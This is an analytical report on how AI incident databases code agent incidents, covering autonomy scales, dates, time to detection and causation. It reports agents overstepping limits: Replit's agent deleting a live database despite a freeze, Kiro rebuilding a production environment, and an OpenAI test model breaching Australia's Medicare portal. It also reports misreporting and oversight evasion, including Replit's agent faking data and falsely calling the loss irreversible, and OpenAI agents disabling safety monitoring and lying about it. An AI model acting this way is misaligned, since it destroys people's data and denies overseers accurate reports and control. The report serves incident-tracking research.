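Software assigns the codes from the MIT taxonomy. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that Mylius built as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and ran on the AIID's full set of reports. For each incident, the tool sends two requests to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic.

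The model responds to the first request by summarising the incident, identifying the reported harms and assigning codes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. These codes place the incident in one of seven risk domains and 23 subdomains, and record the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The model responds to the second request by rating how severe each kind of harm was. Mylius gives it only the structured facts for this step, because commentary in the original articles had led to misclassifications. The tool stores a short justification for every decision that a person can check later. It also rates its confidence that the reports contained enough information.

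The AI Incident Database's page on the MIT taxonomy shows 988 classified incidents, about two-thirds of the database's June 2026 total. The unclassified third probably consists mainly of newer incidents, since Mylius published the classification work in April 2025. If so, it includes many of the agent cases.

The most informative domain for agents is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", where 253 of the 261 incidents are in one subdomain, lack of capability or robustness. The other eight are spread across the remaining subdomains, which include AI that pursues its own goals against those of its users and AI with dangerous capabilities. Such cases may have been rare in the database at the time, or the model may have chosen the broad category whenever an article was vague. The counts alone don't show which. None of the 23 subdomains covers harm from several agents acting together,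 so even a coder who made no mistakes would have to put the coordination between OpenAI's agents under another heading.

Mylius's evidence on accuracy is limited. Spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human evaluator's by one or two points for around 20 percent of incidents, and by much more for a few. Disagreement was more common for harms whose rating depends on the wording of the reports than for countable harms. He calls the tool a proof of concept and says readers should treat its trends as illustrative.

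The 20 percent figure applies only to severity, which the AIID's page doesn't show. The page shows the risk domains and causal codes, for which Mylius gives no error rate, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the MIT codes shown there.

The severity ratings are on a separate site, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, whose software is now run by Arcola AI. The tracker rates 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT, the software's ratings now agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article behind that claim is forthcoming, and the site gives no number, so the comparison is hard to judge, because two experts may not agree very often. Hoffmann and Frase expect reasonable people to disagree especially about intangible harm, so matching human experts would mean much more for deaths than for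 psychological damage.

The lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being rated, so an incident with a minor financial loss gets the same rating as one with no mention of money.

CSET's method seems better for a close study of a few hundred cases. Two people can notice that an article is ambiguous, and their disagreements point to poorly defined fields. But they have to start again by hand for each new taxonomy. Software can quickly recode the whole collection when the categories change, and correcting a faulty instruction can fix the same mistake everywhere. Its errors are more dangerous, though, because one misreading may affect hundreds of incidents in the same direction and look like a trend. Mylius used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so rerunning the tool could also change old codes if Anthropic had updated the model. AIM's automated fields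 have the same weaknesses, and they are also based on only three articles.

A sensible compromise would be to have a model code every incident and two people independently code a random sample each year. The database could then publish kappa separately for each field. Wang and colleagues double-coded 50 candidates to test their screening, so even a small organisation should be able to double-code a modest sample each year.

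### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents lists 29 items, called criteria, that a report can contain. Perset and colleagues wrote it so that reports from different countries could be compared. Governments may adapt it, and it doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

Perset and colleagues drew 88 candidate items from four existing schemes: the AIID, AIM, an OECD system for classifying AI, and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten items that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 others that they considered important.

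Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- title;
- description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- information about the submitter;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- type of harm.

The short list of mandatory items makes reporting easier, but a report could meet the minimum without basic facts: the date, the country, the name of the system or the company behind it. National authorities can make more items mandatory, and they probably should for incidents involving agents.

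The autonomy level is optional. The submitter picks the highest level that applies, on a scale from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human in the loop. The only date field, also optional, records the first known occurrence. There is no field for when someone noticed the problem, so nobody can calculate the time to detection from the structured data.

Cause gets more attention. Every submitter must choose at least one of six links between the system and the incident, or specify another:

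- direct cause;
- contributing factor;
- failure to act;
- overreliance or intentional misuse;
- human error;
- failure to comply with the law.

An entry can carry several labels at once, each with a written explanation. For the outage involving Amazon's Kiro agent, a submitter might tick "direct cause" for the agent's action and "human error" for the access it had inherited. That would be better than blaming one party, but the entry still wouldn't show which condition came first or which one made the other possible unless the submitter explained this in the text.

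One optional field records whether interaction between several AI systems contributed to the incident, which would suit the attack on Hugging Face. The list of tasks fits agents less well because it includes chatbots, content generation and planning but has no clear option for taking actions through tools.

Perset and colleagues wanted AIM to tag the incidents it finds in the news with the framework's new criteria and to let people submit reports in the same format. The OECD has partly implemented the tagging. It says that AIM adds criteria from the framework to its entries, such as the title, summary, country, industry and affected stakeholders. The option to submit reports is still in development, according to the OECD's methodology page.

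For incidents involving agents, accepting open submissions would matter more than adding tags to news stories. The framework has optional items for the steps needed to reproduce an incident and for what the developer or deployer did to stop it. News articles rarely include this information, but an engineer with access to the agent's logs could supply it.

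## How the degree of autonomy is coded

An autonomy code describes how far a system acted without a person approving or watching each step. CSET, Wang and colleagues, and a newer registry built for agents have each written rules for coding autonomy and applied them to real incidents. Their scales differ in more than the number of levels and can place the same system at opposite ends.

### Three scales

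CSET's annotators recorded how autonomously the technology operated "at the time of the incident". The AI Incident Database lists their three levels, of which level 1 is the most autonomous:

- Level 1: the system operates independently, and no person oversees it at the same time.
- Level 2: the system makes decisions or takes actions independently, but a person actively observes it and can override it in real time.
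- Level 3: the system suggests decisions or actions, and a person actively chooses to go ahead with them.

Anyone who merges these codes with a scale that counts upwards has to reverse one of them first.

CSET asked annotators about autonomy at the time of the incident, but it defines autonomy as an AI's "capability to operate independently", which is a property of the product, so the question and the definition can lead to different codes. If a car could drive itself but a safety driver was watching the road, its capability suggests level 1, while the way it was operating suggests level 2. Level 2 seems the better reading, because the question was about the time of the incident.

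Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe a catalogue of 487 agent-related events, known as AIR. They code the highest level of independent action shown in the event and disregard what the product's marketing promises. They explain their four levels mostly through examples, which imply roughly these rules:

- Assistant: the system acts within an interaction that the user started and has no ongoing task of its own.
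- Approval-gated copilot: a consequential action or a connection to a tool has to pass an explicit confirmation step.
- Semi-autonomous: the agent takes consequential actions without approval for each one, but within a task that a user delegated.
- Fully autonomous: the system keeps running and chooses its own actions, and nobody approves them at the time.

Kumar and colleagues use EchoLeak, an attack researchers demonstrated in June 2025, as their example of an assistant. A specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the user never clicked on it. They chose the lowest level because Copilot fetched the email during a session the user had started. Under CSET's rule, the same event could belong at level 1, the highest, because nobody was watching the retrieval or able to override it.

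The example given of a fully autonomous system is the Remoteli bot of 2022, which monitored incoming text and published posts in a continuous loop. This simple posting bot therefore ranks above a coding agent that can build software and delete a database. The ranking makes sense if the level describes only how little people were involved, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of ability or danger.

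Wang and colleagues code autonomy as low or high. It is low if the user directs the work or takes part in it and is involved each time the agent contributes. It is high if the agent takes the lead and acts on its own decisions, while the user only delegates the task, approves the agent's proposals or observes what it has done. They too code the role people actually held at the moment of failure, rather than the role the system was designed to give them.

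Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, a case can count as high autonomy even if a person approves the agent's proposals, while CSET assigns level 3, the least autonomous, when a person chooses whether to follow a system's suggestion. Wang and colleagues use a lawsuit over the copying of open-source code by GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, as an example of high autonomy, although a developer accepts each suggestion. CSET's rule would almost certainly put the same case at level 3. No table could convert one scale to the other, because a coder would have to go back to the facts of each case.

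### Replit's coding agent

Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, while he was testing the agent. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it despite what Lemkin had called a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The agent also produced fake data and wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be rolled back, which delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*.

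Kumar and colleagues code the agent as semi-autonomous. It issued several consequential commands without getting approval for each one, which rules out the two lower levels, but it was working on a coding task Lemkin had given it, so it doesn't reach the top level. Wang and colleagues list the case as high autonomy. Both codes follow easily from the written rules.

CSET never coded the case, and its rule doesn't determine a single level for it. Level 3 doesn't apply, because Lemkin had forbidden changes and nobody chose to go ahead with the deletion. The choice between levels 1 and 2 depends on whether a person was observing the agent and could override it.

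CSET's wording allows either level 1 or level 2. The case for level 2 is that Lemkin was working with the agent, giving it repeated instructions and questioning its answers, and could presumably have ended the session at any time. The case for level 1 is that he learned of the deletion only when it was complete, so nobody observed the action that did the damage. Annotators will lean towards level 2 if they look at the whole session and towards level 1 if they look at the destructive commands.

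The meaning of "can override" is just as uncertain. It might mean that a stop button exists, or that someone has enough time to press it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that in April 2026 a coding agent from Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. Someone watching the screen might have had a stop button but no realistic chance of using it.

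Some events fit neither level. Wang and colleagues cite the case of an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. The repeated stop commands she sent from her phone didn't work, and the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. Level 1 doesn't fit because she was observing, and level 2 doesn't fit because she couldn't override the agent in real time. CSET wrote its rule before such cases were common, and any revived version should separate observing from being able to intervene.

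| Scale | Levels, most autonomous first | What the coder judges | Replit's agent | Published agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 1, 2, 3 | How the system operated at the time of the incident | Not coded; 1 or 2 under the rule | None |
| AIR | Fully autonomous, semi-autonomous, approval-gated copilot, assistant | Highest independent action shown in the event | Semi-autonomous | None |
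| Wang and colleagues | High, low | People's role at the moment of failure | High | Kappa of 0.95 |

### Whether the databases record autonomy

The AIID displays CSET's autonomy codes, so Wang and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC records the autonomy level at which an agent ran. Kumar and colleagues give the AIID partial credit for displaying these codes. But CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, so Wang and colleagues' claim is close to the truth for today's agents.

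The AIID's entry on the Replit case uses only MIT's taxonomy, which classifies the event as a lack of capability or robustness, caused by AI, unintentional, and occurring after deployment. The editor has also added the label "AI agent systems". A researcher can therefore find the case by searching for agents but can't filter it by autonomy.

Wang and colleagues also say that the two repositories don't record who bore the outcome. That is wrong for the AIID, whose Replit entry names Lemkin, SaaStr, the database's end users and developers who use Replit. Their claim about autonomy is better supported for AIAAIC, whose published list of columns from 2024 doesn't include one for autonomy.

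AIM's entries on the two deleted databases have no field for the degree of autonomy, although the framework by Perset and colleagues includes an optional autonomy level. The PocketOS entry and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) both list AI principles, industries, affected stakeholders, harm types, business function and the system's task.

The text of the entries doesn't reliably show how autonomous a system was. In AIM's summaries, the PocketOS system is an "autonomous AI coding agent" and the Replit system is an "AI coding assistant", though each deleted a production database without permission. The task codes don't help much either. AIM codes both entries as "content generation", and adds "goal-driven organisation" for PocketOS and "interaction support/chatbots" for Replit. A search for goal-driven systems would therefore find only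 the PocketOS deletion.

It would also find the OECD's *French Defense Firms Expand AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* (2026), a hazard entry about an investment in military drones. The entry is tagged "Democracy & human autonomy", but that tag refers to an OECD principle about people's freedom, not to how independently a drone operates.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents, has an item for autonomy. Its update note of 23 June lists the item among the new features, as part of an assessment of each incident's effect on national security (AI Incident Tracker, 2025). The assessment rates the impact in five areas, such as critical infrastructure and information warfare, and then classifies the threat by imminence, novelty and autonomy.

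MIT reports that incidents attributed to a fully autonomous system have fallen each year since 2022, and that the large majority involve "human-controlled" systems. These figures can't show whether agents are causing less trouble, because the results page doesn't define either term and its other comparisons stop at 2024. The June 2025 update covered incidents up to number 1116, so it ended shortly before the Replit incident, number 1152.

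The national security setting may also affect what "human-controlled" means. If a criminal uses an image generator to make a fake video of a politician, a person controls the threat, even if they do little while the software runs. Many reported incidents are like this and could account for much of the majority. The item would then mainly record who was behind the harm, not whether anyone could have stopped an agent partway through a task. MIT would need to publish the model's instructions and an error rate for this item before anyone could use the item to compare agents.

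### What one level hides

Besides the autonomy level, Wang and colleagues name several facts about an agent's dealings with people that they would like repositories to record:

- how many actions separated the last human input from the harm;
- whether a checkpoint existed, meaning a point where the agent had to wait for a person;
- whether the outcome could be undone.

No autonomy level can stand in for these, because cases with the same level differ on all of them.

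Two high-autonomy incidents can need different remedies, depending on which checkpoints were already in place. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone tricked it with a request that looked like routine administration. Nothing between the request and the export required approval, so the firm needed to add an approval step. Amazon already required two people to sign off on changes to live systems, but its Kiro agent got past that check with access inherited from an engineer. Amazon therefore needed an approval step that an agent couldn't satisfy with someone else's access.

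All three scales try to code the event, which makes this problem worse. An incident in which an agent acted without approval gets the same code whether the approval step failed or never existed. Coding the design instead would record Kiro as a supervised system and leave out that it acted without approval. A database needs separate fields for how the system was designed to be supervised and what happened in the incident.

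A coder should not record Replit's freeze as a checkpoint, because it was an instruction that the agent was technically able to ignore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced measures that limit what the agent is able to do, regardless of how it interprets its instructions. According to Fortune, they included automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss a project without putting live code at risk.

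Whether a result can be undone is hard to code, partly because the answer changes. The Replit agent said rollback was impossible, and AIM's explanation of its entry refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin recovered the data manually. AIM doesn't update its fields, so anyone who relied on the entry would record as irreversible a loss that Lemkin had already reversed. A useful field would need to show who judged whether the loss was reversible and when, and coders should treat the agent's own account as weak evidence.

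Counting actions since the last human input has a different weakness. A high count suggests that people had many chances to step in, but a low count doesn't rule out serious harm. Google's Antigravity agent erased a user's whole drive partition with one command while clearing a project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Coders would also need a rule for what counts as one action, since an agent can put twenty operations into a single script. Elapsed time might be easier to extract from a log, though news reports rarely give either figure.

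### Reliability against detail

Two bands are a crude measure of autonomy, but Wang and colleagues applied them consistently. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the collection, and their agreement on autonomy had a kappa of 0.95. Kappas for the 12 kinds of failure they also coded were lower, ranging from 0.74 to 0.93.

Kappa compares the share of cases on which coders agree, *p*ₒ, with the share expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

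κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If both coders used the low and high bands in the same proportions as the full collection, about 65 and 35 percent, they would agree by chance about 55 percent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). A kappa of 0.95 then means they agreed on about 98 percent of the 139 incidents and disagreed on roughly three.

This result is impressive, but it only shows that two people who had worked closely together drew the line in the same place. Some of their examples seem to conflict with the written rule. One is an Alexa speaker, listed as low autonomy, that played music at full volume at two in the morning. Its owner was away from home and couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music ended when police entered the flat and unplugged the speaker. It is hard to see how he was involved in what the speaker did. Perhaps the coders thought of a speaker as something that responds to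 commands, whatever happened that night. If so, they were partly coding the kind of product rather than the incident, and a newcomer with only the written rule might well choose the other band.

The two bands also merge situations that differ in ways that matter to agent designers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves a plan before the agent starts and a user who sees only a summary at the end both fall under high autonomy, although only the first can stop the harm. They considered recording approval requirements, background operation and the range of permitted actions, but found that incident reports don't document them consistently enough for reliable coding.

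AIR's experience supports them. Kumar and colleagues tried to record such details but often couldn't find them. The agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records. The sources contain too little detail for them to analyse how much authority the agent held or whether its actions were reversible. In 390 records, or 80 percent, the sources don't report how safety controls performed. Most of this information is missing from the public record, so a more careful coder working from the same articles would have the same gaps.

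Nobody knows how reliably other people would apply the four-level scale. One curator assigned or settled the labels and a second person checked them with the labels in view, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement figure. The extra levels also add less than they appear to. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 169 are semi-autonomous and only 25 are approval-gated. Of those 25, 23 are vulnerabilities or demonstrations that researchers disclosed, which leaves only two attacks or accidents in real use for studying whether approval steps help. Kumar and colleagues note that controls that hold are seldom reported, which probably explains part of the shortage.

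More levels are therefore the wrong way to add detail. Each new level bundles several facts together and forces a coder to guess when one of them is missing. It would be better to keep the two bands for every agent entry, with a clearer rule for devices that act while nobody is there, and to add a few separate questions that coders can answer with yes, no or unknown:

- Did the harmful action need a person's approval?
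- Did anyone see it happening?
- Could that person have stopped it in time?
- Did anyone later reverse it?

For the Replit incident, the published accounts would support coding approval as "no" and reversal as "yes". Coders would probably mark the two questions in between "unknown" until someone asked Lemkin what was on his screen.

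## Dates and time to detection

To show the time to detection, a database has to store both when the harmful action happened and when someone noticed it. A full record of an agent incident would need six dates:

- the harmful action;
- its first effect on somebody;
- detection;
- attribution, when someone established that an AI system was responsible;
- notice to the people or organisations affected;
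- publication.

The first four of the six dates can fall within minutes of each other, as they did when Meta's alignment director watched OpenClaw delete her emails. Attribution can come in stages. Hugging Face publicly blamed an AI agent for the break-in at the company five days before OpenAI announced whose agents were responsible. In a third case, involving an Australian government website, the six dates span more than three months, and official documents give some of them to the minute.

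### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI intended the model to answer from published statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

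OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email at 2.12pm the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The government announced the breach on 24 September, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported it the same day.

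The breach therefore became public 97 days after it happened. Those 97 days divide into three parts:

- at most 54 days until OpenAI documented the breach;
- at least 29 more until it emailed the agency;
- 14 more until the public announcement.

Better monitoring of test runs could have shortened the first part, and a faster decision to notify could have shortened the second. The third part includes a day and a half when the email sat unread, which was the agency's responsibility, not OpenAI's. The portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI documented its vulnerability.

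Time to detection in this incident depends on whose detection is counted. OpenAI took at most 54 days, while Services Australia took 84 days and learned of the breach from an email. Jose and Thomas report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed it.

The figure of 84 days can also arise by mistake. The time from the breach to OpenAI's email was just under 83 days, but subtracting the American date of the breach from the Australian date of the email gives 84. A one-day error hardly matters over three months, but dates without times would be useless for timing an incident in which an agent deletes a database in nine seconds.

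### What each database stores

None of the three databases has a field for detection, so nobody can calculate time to detection from their structured data. The table lists the dates of the Medicare breach beside the fields that could hold them.

| Date | Medicare breach (Australian time) | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 19 June, about 4–5am | Incident date | – | Date of occurrence |
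| First effect | 19 June, in the same session | – | – | – |
| Detection | OpenAI by 12 August, Services Australia on 11 September | – | – | – |
| Attribution to an AI system | By 12 August | – | – | – |
| Notice to those affected | 10 September, 2.42am | – | – | – |
| Publication | 24 September | Date of each report | Entry date, roughly | – |

The AI Incident Database gives each incident one date, to the day. Its submission form also has a field for each report's publication date, although entry pages may show only the year beside a report. The date on which an editor created the incident ID is separate from both. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that the lag between an event and its ID can vary considerably, so a high ID number doesn't mean the event was recent.

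AIM's listing shows one date per entry, also to the day, which seems to be based on news coverage. The OECD entry on the Hugging Face attack is dated 25 July, but the attack is dated 11 to 13 July in its summary. An entry on the Medicare breach would similarly be dated 24 September or soon after, with June mentioned only in the text.

AIAAIC's columns from September 2024 include two dates, one for the system's release and one for the event. Agarwal and Nene don't state how precise either date is. The only interval a researcher could calculate from them is how long the system had been available before the event. The Medicare agent was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so its release date would be blank.

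The "timing" code in MIT's taxonomy records whether a risk arose before or after deployment, not how long it took to detect. The AI Incident Database page on the taxonomy shows 958 of 988 incidents as post-deployment, 22 as pre-deployment and eight as other. An error caught in a second and one that went unnoticed for a year would get the same code if both products were already on sale. The code can separate test incidents from accidents with commercial products such as Replit's agent. MIT counts a system as deployed once end users, and not just its developers, are using it, so the Medicare breach would probably be pre-deployment. But a researcher would not learn from the code that OpenAI took weeks to find the breach.

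### The gap before the first report

With no detection date, the obvious substitute in the AIID is the gap between the incident date and the earliest report. Someone normally has to notice an event before anyone can write about it, so the gap should be at least as long as the time to detection:

publication − action = (detection − action) + (publication − detection)

The gap is an upper bound on time to detection because the last term can't be negative, but the bound can be very loose. For the Medicare breach the gap is 97 days, though OpenAI had detected the breach within 54. Lemkin discovered the Replit deletion almost at once, so nearly the whole gap would be the time the story took to reach the press. A long gap could mean that nobody was watching the agent or that somebody knew and kept quiet, and the two dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

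The bound also assumes that the incident date is right. It fails if an editor enters the disclosure date because the source gives no earlier one, or because the disclosure is easier to verify. For example, Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July 2026. Claude models had attacked real companies during cybersecurity tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, which collects entries with that label, dates all three incidents 30 July.

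Subtracting one date from the other gives zero days, which implies that the breaches became public the day they happened. If the first test took place in April, it was between 91 and 120 days old by that date. The written descriptions contain some better evidence about time. According to one, a malicious software package that a Claude model published while pursuing a fictional target ran on 15 real systems and was available for about an hour, but a search by date can't find that duration.

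Google's Gemini reportedly got into three companies' protected systems during a similar test. Jose and Thomas list Google among the companies that had disclosed such incidents by 24 September. The AIID's entry has a single report. If the only source is a company's first public statement and it omits the date of the test, an editor has no earlier date to enter.

An editor could likewise date the Medicare breach 18 June, 19 June or 24 September. Either June date would give a gap of about 14 weeks. The September date would give no gap and would move the incident from the second quarter to the third. Anyone who plots agent incidents by month should first check how many of the dates are disclosure dates, because one company can create a spike by publishing the results of a long internal review on a single day.

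### Dates that are uncertain or cover a long period

Some incidents have no single correct date. Paeth and colleagues call this problem temporal ambiguity, and their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm, so the incident has no clear start. It has no clear end either, because some of the families' children went into foster care and the harm continued long after the accusations. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to date because they consist of many small events and may still be going on when an editor writes the entry.

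A date field that accepts only one day can't record all this. Atherton lists a four-year campaign, in which someone deceived a Welsh teenager with apparently AI-generated images, under the single date 13 July 2026. The same list gives the date of Google's inadequate warnings of the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey as 3 February 2023, three days before the earthquake struck.

Other dates look like placeholders. One incident, in which a man in Somerset reportedly lost £140,000 to a deepfake advertisement, is dated 1 January 2020. Among incidents 1471 to 1592 in Atherton's list, 119 have a date, and 14 of those fall on the first of a month. If the dates were spread evenly, about four would. Some of the 14 may be correct, but several probably mean only that the incident happened sometime that month or year. Three more entries have no date. Leaving the date blank is more honest than entering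 a placeholder, and more useful to anyone calculating an interval.

Agent incidents can also unfold over a long period. According to the OECD's summary of one account of the Hugging Face attack, agents coordinated "for months" through an internal message board. The incident could be dated from the first unauthorised message, the first escape from the test environment or the first intrusion at Hugging Face. Time to detection would be much longer if measured from the first message than from the first intrusion.

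Paeth and colleagues also distinguish facts that an editor can't get from facts that no longer exist. The time of the Medicare breach was unavailable to the public until OpenAI and the Australian government released it. It would have been unattainable if OpenAI had kept no logs of its test runs or if someone had destroyed them. An agent that can disable monitoring could also destroy the logs that show when it acted. An OECD entry of 21 October 2026 records that two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened internal safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, and that one later lied about it.

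The GMF taxonomy marks each code as known or potential, so a reader can tell an established cause from an expert's guess. Marking dates the same way would stop researchers from treating an uncertain date, such as 1 January 2020, as a measurement. Recording a start date and an end date, and allowing either to be unknown, would solve most of the remaining problems.

### Late discovery in AIM

AIM's four-day limit starts on the day Event Registry first registers an event, which is when news coverage begins, not when the harm occurs. A breach that goes unreported for three months can therefore still enter AIM. The limit causes problems after the first coverage, because stories about late discoveries tend to come out in pieces.

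The Medicare story broke on 24 September. In their report that day, Jose and Thomas dated the breach to June and the notice to 10 September, but gave no date for OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI gave one in its 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online reported on the 29th. That was five days after the story broke, so AIM would probably treat the later articles as a separate event.

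The apology also changed OpenAI's account of the incident. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. AIM doesn't update an entry's summary or fields, so an entry written on the first day would not include the discovery date or mention that credentials were retrieved. The documents that give times to the minute came out on 23 November, two months too late to be used in that entry.

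AIM's grouping step might still connect the later articles to the first entry. If it didn't, AIM would hold two or three entries, dated September and November, for an event that happened one morning in June. AIM repeatedly created separate entries for the Hugging Face attack, including OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), an entry dated 23 July about a bill in Congress.

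The text of the summaries sometimes indicates how long detection took. The OECD entry of 25 July describes the Hugging Face attack as undetected by OpenAI "for days", while people who spoke to reporters put the delay at a week, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. A researcher could collect such phrases by hand, but would have to decide each time which party's detection of the incident the phrase refers to.

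The OECD explains that the short window catches articles at the peak of media coverage. That suits a robotaxi crash, where the main facts are public within a day or two, but it suits agents badly, at least when the developer discovers the harm by rereading old logs. The OECD describes writing the fields only once as its current practice, so it may intend to change this. Writing them again whenever a new article joins an entry would be a modest improvement, with the most effect on harms discovered in old logs.

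### How security breach records handle time

Computer security has a better model in VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), a schema that Verizon developed for describing security breaches. Its timeline starts with the date of the incident, and only the year is required. Separate fields record how long the initial compromise, data removal, discovery and containment took. Each has a number and a unit, so an investigator who knows only that discovery took months can enter "months" without inventing a date. Another field records how the breach was discovered, including whether the victim or an outsider found it.

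For the Medicare breach, Services Australia could record that an outsider discovered it after 84 days and that containment took about four more. The timeline follows the victim, so it has no obvious place for OpenAI's own discovery in August. That makes sense for a conventional hack, because the intruder knows from the start what it is doing. When an agent breaks in without its developer's knowledge, the developer also has to detect the breach, so a schema for agents would need separate discovery dates for the victim and the developer.

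VERIS also depends on information that a news-based database doesn't have. Someone at the affected organisation has to find the first intrusion in the logs, work out when staff first noticed it, and agree to release those times before journalists can report them. In the Medicare case, the times became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the documents. A private company would face no such request, although some laws would require it to notify a regulator.

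The public collection of breaches recorded in VERIS has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It draws on disclosed breaches, and Kumar and colleagues note that it comes with a warning that legal requirements skew which breaches it receives. Their own agent registry covers events by date of disclosure, and they caution that even those dates vary in precision.

Evidence about incidents involving agents is harder to obtain because much of it belongs to the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that existing reporting processes rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces as it works. Those records could show when the agent was first blocked and when it got round the block. Services Australia had no alert of its own, so its staff searched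 their logs to check whether OpenAI's account was complete.

The AIID could still add two optional fields to its agent entries. One would record who first noticed the harm and when, and the other would record when those affected were told. Most of these fields would be blank at first. For the Medicare breach, an editor could have filled in both by the end of September from OpenAI's apology and the first news reports.

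## How causes and responsibility are coded

The cause of an incident is harder to establish than its timing. OpenAI could search its logs to find out when its agent entered the Medicare portal, but an incident usually requires several conditions to hold at once, and people disagree about which one matters most. The databases mostly store labels, such as "AI" or "human", and the names of a developer and a deployer. Labels are easy to count, but they omit the order of the conditions, which matters a great deal in the case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

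### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and a service went down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this one went ahead without it.

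In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026), Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon also described a much smaller outage, which affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the outage.

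Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, so the accounts conflict less than they appear to from the headlines. They are harder to reconcile on the two-person check. According to press reports, the check already existed and Kiro got past it, but Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. If no such check applied to that engineer's role in December, "bypassed" is too strong.

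Put in order, the two accounts give roughly this chain:

1. Amazon let Kiro act with the permissions of the engineer using it.
2. The engineer's role had broader permissions than Amazon intended.
3. Nobody else had to approve the change before it took effect.
4. Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it.
5. Cost Explorer went down in one region for about 13 hours.

A coder could defend "AI" as the cause because, in the fourth step, Kiro chose a drastic way to do its task. "Misconfiguration" is just as defensible, since a narrower role would have blocked the deletion whatever Kiro decided. "Human" is equally defensible because people set up the role and decided that an agent should inherit it.

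All three may well pass a but-for test. Amazon's argument shows that anyone with those permissions could have done the damage, but not that an engineer working by hand would have done it. Neither account includes the engineer's instructions to Kiro, which would help settle that question. Paeth and colleagues warn that any causal link between an AI system and a harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, which may be impossible to know.

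### What the causal fields would record

CSET's test and the OECD's definition could each exclude the outage, for different reasons. CSET requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour. An annotator who accepted the press version, in which the agent's own decision started the deletion, would probably find that link, but one who accepted Amazon's version could conclude that AI was only part of a larger system that failed. The OECD's definition covers harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", so an indirect link would be enough. But the event must still involve a recognised harm, and a spending dashboard is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure.

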